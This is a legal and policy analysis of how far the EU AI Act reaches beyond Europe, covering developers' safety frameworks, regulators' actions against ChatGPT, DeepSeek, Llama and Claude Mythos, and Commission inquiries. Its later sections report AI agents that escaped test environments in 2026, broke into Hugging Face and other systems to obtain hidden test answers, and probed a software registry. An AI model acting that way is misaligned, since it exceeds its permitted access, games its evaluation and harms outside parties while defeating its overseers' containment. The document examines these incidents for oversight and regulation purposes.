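Siegmann and Anderljung's de facto argument builds on Bradford's, so it depends on what a separate version for the rest of the world would cost. They thought it would often be expensive, because some rules affect choices made early in development. A company would have to split its product at that point, which they call "early forking", and then maintain two sets of software. They expected this to matter most for requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity, and for products such as medical devices. They thought it less likely for credit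 scoring, where markets are more regional.

The proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models, which Siegmann and Anderljung called foundation models. They still thought developers might make these models comply with European rules by default, so that customers' products would comply too. As for the de jure effect, they expected other governments to copy rules that those governments considered good or that spared their exporters from meeting two standards.

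Crum doubts both effects. On the de facto effect, he argues that AI applications lack the network effects of social media, that customers can switch between models easily, and that companies can tailor their products to each country, so they would have little reason to sell one version everywhere. On the de jure effect, he argues that regulators are too uncertain about the risks of AI for anyone to have a finished answer. The Act mostly sets procedures and leaves the standards for later, so other states have little definite to copy. He expects "experimentalist governance", Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's term for a process in which governments try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow what works.

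Crum's point about the market holds better for applications than for the models underneath them, because separate versions of a model cost much more to make. Since he wrote, the code has also made the law more definite by adding deadlines and a list of risks that signatories must assess.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu raised a different concern in a 2024 article, which Crum summarises. They accept that the Act might become a global standard, but they think product safety law, on which the EU modelled it, is too limited a template for protecting fundamental rights. In their view, a successful Brussels effect would therefore spread a law that fails at one of its own aims. The code gives their argument some support, because it requires signatories to assess whether a model could help build a weapon but leaves them much more freedom over whether to treat discrimination as a systemic risk.

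### What developers have done since

Frontier developers generally publish one safety framework for the whole company, which looks like the de facto effect that Siegmann and Anderljung predicted. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared five of these frameworks with the code:

| Developer | Framework | Date of version | Position on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
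| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | Signed |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Signed |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | 14 July 2025 | Refused |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Signed the safety chapter |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Signed |

Given the dates, the code is a poor explanation for why these documents exist. OpenAI and Anthropic published their first frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, all five companies promised to publish one. Meta kept that promise but refused to sign the code. Developers probably also influenced the code, since its drafters could build on what developers were already doing, much as Crum's theory would suggest.

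The code may still have changed what companies put in their frameworks or how they describe them. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But a company can describe its existing practice in European terms without changing it. METR, which tests AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for a hypothetical developer. The template draws mainly on the code and secondarily on existing company policies and California's SB 53, so a single document could plausibly be used in both the EU and California.

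California's SB 53 is the main rival to the code as an explanation for what developers have done since the law took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most leading American developers are based in California and would have to obey it even if they sold nothing in Europe. SB 53 explains the publication of full frameworks better than the code does, because the code requires at most a public summary.

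SB 53 and the code differ enough to allow some tests of European influence. SB 53 makes developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, while the code generally requires them to use some. SB 53 deals with catastrophic harms, such as mass deaths from a weapon or a cyberattack, and does not cover manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its worldwide framework in September 2025, two months after the code made covering that risk compulsory. The addition is better evidence of European influence than the framework's existence, though Google's researchers had already studied manipulation and the company might have added it anyway.

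OpenAI is a clearer test because it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in its framework in April 2025, then signed a code that requires it to assess manipulation. If OpenAI put the risk back into its worldwide framework, the code would be the most likely cause. If it addressed manipulation only in its reports to the AI Office, the code would have changed only those reports, unless the results led OpenAI to change the model.

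Meta is a useful comparison because it is subject to the Act and to SB 53 but has not signed the code. If it used outside evaluators as much as the signatories do, the code itself would seem to add little, although the Act might still explain the practice. Isolating the Act's effect would require looking at models that a developer sells only outside the EU. If the developer tested and protected them as carefully as the models it sells in the EU, access to the European market could not be the main reason. Conduct since autumn 2026 will be harder to interpret because President Trump has agreed an AI pact with technology companies that, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), leaves the policing to them.

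## When access is cut off: ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude Mythos

The frontier developers that signed the code still sell in Europe, so it is hard to tell from their conduct how they would respond to exclusion. Better evidence comes from four episodes in which people in Europe lost access to a model or never got it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Meta has withheld some Llama models from European developers since 2024, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The Commission's power to stop sales under the AI Act played no part in these episodes because it took effect only in August 2026.

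### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It acted under the GDPR, as the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023), the main grounds were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for training on it, and risked giving out false information about them. The Garante also objected that the company did not check users' ages.

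OpenAI, not the Garante, cut off users in Italy, and it immediately offered to cooperate, according to the legal database IRIS Merlin. Within two weeks the company had a list of conditions for returning, which the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, make users in Italy declare that they were adults, and give people a way to correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to justify training on users' data by their consent or by "legitimate interest" rather than by its contract with them. Legitimate interest doesn't require consent but gives people a right to object.

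OpenAI also had to give people who had never used ChatGPT an easy way to object to its use of their data. Their complaint did not depend on a sale in Italy, because OpenAI could have collected their data from the web without having any customers there. Blocking Italian users stopped OpenAI from collecting their new conversations, but it removed nothing from the model it had already trained.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline, as Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported. Most of the changes applied only in Europe. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI created a "welcome back" page for Italy and a form that let all European users keep their chats out of training. In its statement, quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*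 (2023), the Garante mentions only one change for people outside Europe, which is that they received some of the new information.

This looks like case A in the earlier example, where the developer complies only in Europe because a separate version costs little to make. The Garante had asked for notices, forms and age checks, none of which required OpenAI to train a new model. Losing one national market for four weeks was enough to make OpenAI give new rights to users across Europe, but Americans gained little.

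The Garante continued its investigation and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a legal basis and failing to report a data breach. This was the only final GDPR decision on generative AI in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

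*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court ruled on which authority could act, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU normally answers to that country's authority for its cross-border processing. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier infringements, but the court held that it should have sent the whole file to Ireland, where the allegations can still be pursued.

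The temporary order achieved more than the fine because it threatened OpenAI with an immediate loss that would grow every day until OpenAI made a few cheap changes. The court's ruling also gives foreign developers a reason to open an office in the EU, since a developer without one can face proceedings from every national authority at once.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, had no such office. When its chatbot suddenly became popular in January 2025, the Garante asked what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

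The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, confirms that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores. But the website still worked, and people who had already registered could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied. It ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing their data.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not cut off its Italian users, and the Garante lacked the means to do so itself. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italian law lets authorities make internet providers block illegal betting sites and pirated football, but contained no such power for breaches of privacy law. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers, whose members do not include the largest companies, to point out the offence.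 The association said it was open to discussion but blocked nothing.

The order was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). But DeepSeek's website was still working. On 10 December 2025, officials from another Italian body, the competition authority AGCM, asked the chatbot how it was and recorded its reply.

The AGCM was investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Its decision, AGCM (2025), accepted DeepSeek's promises to show a permanent warning in Italian and translate its terms of use, which the AGCM described as the site's first customisation for any country. DeepSeek, which had denied being in the Italian market, was now adapting its website to Italian users with the AGCM's approval, while defying another authority's order.

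DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data and adjusting its models after training. Unlike the banner, this would affect users everywhere. The promise is weak evidence of Italian influence, though, because any developer wants its chatbot to be wrong less often. The AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*, 2026).

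### What DeepSeek stood to lose

Italy was probably worth little to DeepSeek financially, since the chatbot was free and the AGCM found that the company had run no advertising campaigns there. The Garante's order was also a weaker threat than it seemed. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example had a European business worth 12 units and would have paid 5 to comply. If an order removed its app but three quarters of its customers carried on through the website, the developer would lose only about 3 units, which is less than the cost of complying.

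DeepSeek did not treat every regulator this way. The table uses the accounts of Christakis and Raj and the AGCM.

| Authority | Demand | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|---|
| Garante, Italy (January 2025) | Stop processing the data of people in Italy | Removed the app but kept the website open |
| Privacy commission, South Korea (February 2025) | Suspend new downloads and correct a list of faults | Suspended downloads on 15 February, reported compliance on 28 April and resumed service that day |
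| AGCM, Italy (April 2025) | Warn users about hallucinations | Offered binding promises in September |
| Data protection commissioner, Berlin (May 2025) | Stop unlawful transfers of data to China or withdraw the app from German stores | Did not comply |
| Data protection authority, Greece (May 2025) | Appoint a representative in the EU | Appointed a firm in Vienna within a week |

In Europe, DeepSeek met inexpensive demands, such as appointing a representative or adding a banner. It resisted costlier ones, such as keeping Europeans' data out of China, which could mean running a separate service for them. Berlin's commissioner then asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app as illegal content, but both left it in their German stores.

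South Korea got more concessions from DeepSeek than Europe did. DeepSeek stopped sending users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company and let users keep their prompts out of training, an option that Europeans still lacked in January 2026. Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons. The Korean commission had a record of harsh enforcement, including an order to destroy AI models built on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also put more pressure on foreign companies to have an accountable local representative. Finally, DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one, although this is a guess.

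The regulators' different approaches may also matter. The Korean commission let existing users keep their access and gave DeepSeek a way to return to the app stores, much as the Garante had given OpenAI a way to return. The Garante's order against DeepSeek contains no conditions for returning. DeepSeek had made such conditions less likely by denying that the law applied, but a company that sees no way to return has less reason to cooperate. DeepSeek was also small, reportedly with fewer than 200 employees, and regulators in a dozen countries were writing to it at the same time.

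### Copies that anyone can download

The Garante's order did not cover DeepSeek's open weights. The company had released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone download it, change it and offer it to others. Techdirt's *DeepSeek App Blocked In Italy After Privacy Complaint Under EU's GDPR* points out that Microsoft had already announced a version on its own servers, and that businesses could run the model themselves.

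If they ran DeepSeek's model on their own computers, Italians could use it without the data transfers that most worried the Garante. A copy on a company's computers in Milan, for example, doesn't send employees' questions to China. Techdirt notes that a privacy risk remains, because the training data may have contained personal information that users could extract with the right prompts.

Open weights make it harder for regulators to protect people by excluding a model. An order to withdraw the model leaves existing copies in use, and a criminal who has one can train away its safeguards. The developer would lose its European business, but potential victims, such as a hospital in Lisbon, would be no safer. The threat of exclusion therefore has to influence the developer before it publishes the weights, when nobody may yet know what the model can do.

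DeepSeek also spread quickly in places that European regulators cannot reach. Christakis and Raj cite an American government evaluation which found that downloads of its models from Hugging Face rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release. They also cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 43% in Russia and 18% in Ethiopia, but low shares in Europe and North America. They conclude that the European model loses leverage when a company can reach global scale without wealthy Western markets.

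That conclusion fits DeepSeek better than it fits most frontier developers. Downloads of a free model bring in no revenue by themselves. A company that must recover the cost of an expensive training run will struggle to do so without customers in rich countries, so it could give up the Ethiopian market more easily than the German one. The figures do show that the EU has little hold over a developer with another source of money, such as a profitable parent company or a supportive government.

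### Meta and the multimodal Llama models

Meta kept a product out of the EU without being ordered to. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would soon release a multimodal version of Llama, able to work with images, audio and video as well as text, but not in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the dispute concerned the GDPR, not the AI Act, which had not yet entered into force.

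In May, Meta announced plans to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, and offered people a way to opt out. Regulators ordered it to pause in June, and privacy authorities then sent it dozens of questions. Meta said that its models needed European data to reflect the region's language and culture, and that Google and OpenAI were already training on such data.

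Meta planned to release the model in the United Kingdom, whose privacy law is nearly identical to the EU's, so the wording of the law cannot fully explain why Meta withheld it from the EU. A Meta representative told Axios that EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret the rules. Keeping the model out of the EU reduced Meta's legal risk. In this case the developer also used exclusion as a threat, which put pressure on the regulators because European companies would fall behind and blame them.

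Meta has restricted EU access to its multimodal Llama models. When it released Llama 3.2, users in the EU could not download the multimodal versions from Hugging Face, according to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also gives no rights over the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. This restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models.

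A start-up in Lyon therefore may not build an app on multimodal Llama 4, but its founder may use an American app built on it. Meta's answers to developers' questions also allow someone who lives in the EU and works directly for a non-EU company to use the models for that job, though not for personal projects. The exclusion held back European developers more than it kept Europeans from using the model. It would not have stopped a criminal, who could ignore the licence and get a copy of the weights from someone outside the EU who had downloaded them.

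Europeans can still use the text-only Llama models. But Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's newest model, Muse Spark, isn't part of the Llama family and has no open weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the model powers the company's own Meta AI assistant. The new assistant launched first in the United States, and Meta said more countries would follow within weeks (Linington, 2026). Other companies could use the model only through a private preview for selected partners. Meta has said that later models in the family may be open. For now, it controls access through its own servers, so it can withhold the model from a country far more effectively than it could through a licence.

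### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in April 2026 and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public everywhere because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. European governments had an interest in the model because it could be used for both attack and defence.

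At first the Commission could only ask for access to Claude Mythos, because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for models, and the code of practice Anthropic had signed was voluntary. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that between April and August Anthropic offered access to the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). ENISA advises and supports the Commission but does not enforce the AI Act, and the Act did not require Anthropic to make the offer.

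A Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. She added that from August, requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would be mandatory.

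Even then, the Commission's powers would depend on whether Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market. Supplying it to a single European bank might be enough. If every selected organisation were outside the EU and the model had no other link to Europe, Anthropic could argue that the Act's duties for models did not apply. A developer that limits a release because the model is dangerous may therefore have fewer duties under the Act than one that sells a safer model to everybody.

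The mandatory access would also serve a narrower purpose than many Europeans wanted. It would let the AI Office examine the model for risks and breaches of the rules, but it would not let the hospital in Lisbon use the model to find security flaws in its own network. In July 2026, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that models with strong hacking abilities had to be safe and that "Europeans must have access to use them".

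A market-access rule can help with the first aim but not the second, because it can't make a developer sell. Expensive conditions may make a developer less willing to offer the model to Europeans. The Commission's plan therefore relies on persuasion and on building Europe's own capacity. The Commission and ENISA would write a "blueprint" to help developers and European organisations decide who gets access to such models and on what terms. The Commission also planned a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026. Virkkunen argued that Europe could not rely only on foreign systems for its security.

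For the patients in Lisbon, the restriction was still probably better than an immediate public release. Fewer people could use the model for an attack, and if one of the selected organisations made the hospital's software, the hospital might get a fix without hearing of Mythos. But Anthropic chose the organisations, and if it left out a hospital's supplier, neither the hospital nor its government could appeal.

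### Harm without a local sale

Blocking a product works best against harm that comes from using it locally. If Italy could completely block DeepSeek's own service, the company could no longer collect what Italians type into it. A block does much less for an Italian whose old blog posts are already in a model's training data. It does almost nothing for the hospital, which can be attacked even if the developer has no customers in Europe.

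The EU's leverage then depends on whether the developer wants to sell Europeans something else. Anthropic sells its other models in Europe, so it had a commercial reason to be helpful about Mythos before the law required anything. This influence is real but an insecure basis for protection, because if the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model, the Commission can't lawfully punish the company through the models it does sell. A developer with no European business would have even less reason to cooperate. A model can also be dangerous without being released or sold. In 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments and reached outside systems.

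## The 2026 inquiries into AI agents that left their test environments

The best-known escape became public on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models behind them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. The agents broke in during an OpenAI evaluation to get the hidden answers to their test, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations. Neither company had planned the intrusions.

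Two more OpenAI cases had emerged by mid-September. Agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum, and independent researchers reported that other agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May.

The hospital in Lisbon could suffer the same kind of break-in from a model that is not sold in Europe. The Commission's inquiries therefore test whether a rule that sets conditions for selling in the EU can also govern how a developer works before it has a product to sell.

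### Reports, requests and a possible investigation

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office under Article 55's duty to report serious incidents. But Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", so the report evidently did not reach legislators.

OpenAI filed no formal report on the other two cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. If that account is right, the RubyGems case may not have been serious enough to report. The Act leaves the threshold unclear, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly. Companies have less reason to fear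 reporting because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

The AI Office first used its new powers in the last week of August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the office did not ask every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with the copyright rules. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

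OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises. The timing is slightly unclear, since some accounts do not separate these requests from the August ones. The main public steps in the autumn were as follows:

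- **9 October.** The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. The same day, Virkkunen called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported.
- **12 October.** Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. Several Chinese companies had received binding requests too.
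- **14 October.** Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the inquiries to the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations.
- **25 November.** The Commission described its questions in public. It had asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The panel had contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.
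- **4 December.** Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January.

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". This was still the position on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not found that either company broke the Act. But its requests had already led two American companies to answer a European regulator's questions about their internal tests before anyone had settled whether the Act covers those tests.

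### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(6) of the Act, one of two relevant exemptions, covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It offers little protection to a company testing a model it sells or intends to sell.

Article 2(8) is much broader. It exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before it is placed on the market, whatever the company plans to do with it later. On its face, this covers the evaluation of OpenAI's unreleased model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the legislators never envisaged agents escaping during tests.

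There are three ways to argue that an escape takes a test outside the exemption. One relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which withholds the exemption from testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of such testing fits the escape badly, even though Hugging Face's systems were part of the real world. It covers the temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about it, and OpenAI didn't intend to try out its agents on Hugging Face. Still, the exclusion suggests that the legislators exempted testing because they expected it to stay away from the public.

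Another argument is that the company had already placed the model on the market by using it internally. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including testing of this kind, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This is easier to accept for internal uses that affect Europeans' rights, such as suspending French accounts, than for testing. If testing alone counted, an exemption for testing models before they are placed on the market would cover almost nothing.

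The remaining argument is that the model enters the market by escaping. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers may come under the Act, despite the Act's commitment not to interfere with scientific research. But those academics make something available for others to use. When an agent breaks into a company's network, the company gets no use of the model, and nobody has supplied it in the course of business. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service, and he seems right.

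Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, wanted the Commission to say how it reads the exemption. He told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world. His argument gives legislators a good reason to close the gap, but it doesn't show that the current Act already does so.

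### The duties of a developer that already sells in Europe

The Commission could make a stronger case from the duties that both companies already have. OpenAI and Anthropic sell advanced models in the EU, and Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and mitigate systemic risks "that may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, and the Hugging Face break-in involved both. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

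How well this argument works depends on when the developer sells the model it was testing.

Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model is placed on the market. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe when it ran the evaluation, the exemption did not cover tests of Sol. Accounts differ on whether Sol had been released. The Next Web called it a flagship model, while MLex described the models in the incident as unreleased. OpenAI might also argue that it tested a different version from the one it sold, perhaps one with fewer safeguards. The Commission's guidelines weaken that argument because they treat a model that its provider develops further after the main training run as the same model, still within its lifecycle.

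If the model later goes on sale, the developer must by then have assessed the risks from its development, and an assessment that omitted an escape would be inadequate. The copyright duty covers earlier training in the same way. A developer that wants to launch in July has a reason to test carefully in April, even if the AI Office can't intervene until July.

If the model never goes on sale, the Commission would have to rely on the other models that the company sells. Article 55 is most naturally read as imposing duties for each model with systemic risk that a provider places on the market, which excludes a prototype that stays in California. But a company probably tests its products with much the same staff, procedures and computer systems as its prototypes. If a prototype escaped, the containment used to assess the company's next product may be equally weak. The Commission can ask about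 that containment without claiming any authority over the prototype.

This last point seems the firmest basis for the Commission's questions, since they concern what the companies have changed in their general practices. It would also support a finding that a company's current risk assessment is inadequate, but it would not easily support a fine for the prototype's escape.

The code of practice slightly strengthens the Commission's position, because both companies signed it and some of its promises apply before release. The promises cannot extend a law that exempts testing, but they make it awkward for a signatory to argue that its pre-release safety work does not concern the AI Office.

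Timing is another difficulty. Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine only in August 2026, after the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. A company could object to a fine for conduct that carried no such penalty at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same weaknesses persisted in August or later.

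### Whether harm in Europe changes the answer

"We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, but once an escaped model affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compared the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

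The comparison explains why a government would want such a power, but not where the Act grants it. The official's position resembles the effects principle, under which international law might allow the EU to pass a law against escapes that hurt Europeans. However, the Act's duties for models depend on a sale, so harm in Lisbon would not trigger them for an unsold model. The Act's separate rule for AI systems whose output people use in the EU provides little basis for the power either, because the victims of a break-in do not use the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

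Harm in Europe matters more once the Act applies for some other reason. A risk is systemic only if it has a significant impact on the EU market, so an intrusion that affects European customers is good evidence that the risk was systemic. Such harm may also make an incident serious enough to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by Maarten Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity.

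Other laws may apply even if nothing has been sold. Article 2(8) requires exempt testing to comply with the rest of EU law, so a developer whose agent copied patients' records from the hospital in Lisbon could still face questions under the GDPR. In California, a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

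### What the outcome would mean for unreleased models

The dispute leaves roughly three readings of the Act. The table applies them to a model its developer has not yet released. In the first two cases, the developer already sells other advanced models in the EU.

| Reading of the Act | Weak containment, but no escape | An escape that harms the hospital in Lisbon | The same escape by a developer with no EU sales |
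|---|---|---|---|
| The exemption covers all testing before release | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The exemption ends when an escape affects the EU market | Not covered | Covered | Covered on paper |
| A provider's risk duties include how it tests new models | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

If the exemption covers all testing before release, Europeans have almost no influence over a model while its developer keeps it private. Virkkunen told journalists that a company which considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. On this reading, the Act would not cover the system of a company that followed her advice, even while the company kept running it at a site where agents had already left their test environments.

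A broad exemption would give companies a reason to describe more of their work as testing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision", and discusses using the Act's exemptions as one type. Competition limits this tactic because a developer must eventually sell something to pay for its training runs. But the developer could still use a model internally for months, which may be when the model is most dangerous to outsiders.

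The reading that depends on an escape's effects would give the AI Office influence mainly after the damage, though in principle the threat of a fine could make developers more careful beforehand. Take again the developer with a worldwide revenue of 100 units and a maximum fine of 3. Suppose better containment costs 1 unit a year and, without it, there is a one-in-fifty chance each year of an escape that affects the EU. The average fine avoided is at most 0.06 a year, far less than the cost of better containment. If the AI Office could instead inspect the containment and had an even chance each year of finding and fining the weakness, the average fine would be up to 1.5, and the improvement could pay for itself. These figures leave out what an escape would cost the developer in lawsuits and lost customers, which may well exceed the fine.

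Whether such a rule applies also depends largely on luck. A developer with poor containment can't predict whether an escaped agent will enter a server in Lyon or one in Nairobi, and only entering the server in Lyon would clearly bring the developer under the Act.

A duty that covers how a provider tests new models would do the most for people outside the United States, including those with no vote in Brussels. A company can give French users a separate privacy form, but it can't contain an agent for Europe alone. Better containment in California would protect the person in Nairobi as much as the patients in Lisbon. The duty would also extend European law furthest into American workplaces, because engineers in San Francisco would have to run their experiments to a standard their employer accepted in order to sell a different product in France.

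The AI Office can keep a model off the European market, though Scannell told MLex that it cannot and that fines are its strongest power. He doubts that the Office could do much even if the law were on its side, and he has a point about unreleased models, since there is no sale to stop. The Commission could lawfully threaten the company's other products only if the Act covers how the company tests.

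### Who would do the checking

The AI Office has few people for this work. According to The Next Web, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, slightly fewer than Virkkunen had told Parliament. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that this unit and the one for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027. Even if most of those posts went to the evaluation unit, it would have fewer than the 100 people that the chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked for.

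Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Since then, the office has sent requests to several frontier developers and taken on more than 30 copyright inquiries and the questions about escapes. To tell what is missing from a company's account of its test environment, the office needs the kind of staff that company would most like to hire.

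The Scientific Panel gives the office more expertise. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, and they advise on risks and on how to evaluate models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of them can issue an alert about a systemic risk, after which the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. Euronews reported that at the special meeting in October, panel members raised concerns that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported.

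The panel also has members from outside Europe. The European Commission allows at most three nationals of any country, and its list of members includes two Americans, two Canadians, an Australian, a Chinese national and an Egyptian. It shows no nationals of countries in sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. Members serve as experts and do not represent their countries, so having a national on the panel does not give a country's people a vote.

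More staff and better experts would not be enough for the AI Office to learn of an escape that a developer had not disclosed or had failed to notice. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems case about four months after it happened. The office has opened channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and for complaints from citizens and businesses. The hospital in Lisbon could therefore report a break-in to it, but the hospital might have no way of knowing that the intruder was an AI agent or whose agent it was.

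## American objections, retaliation and America's own controls

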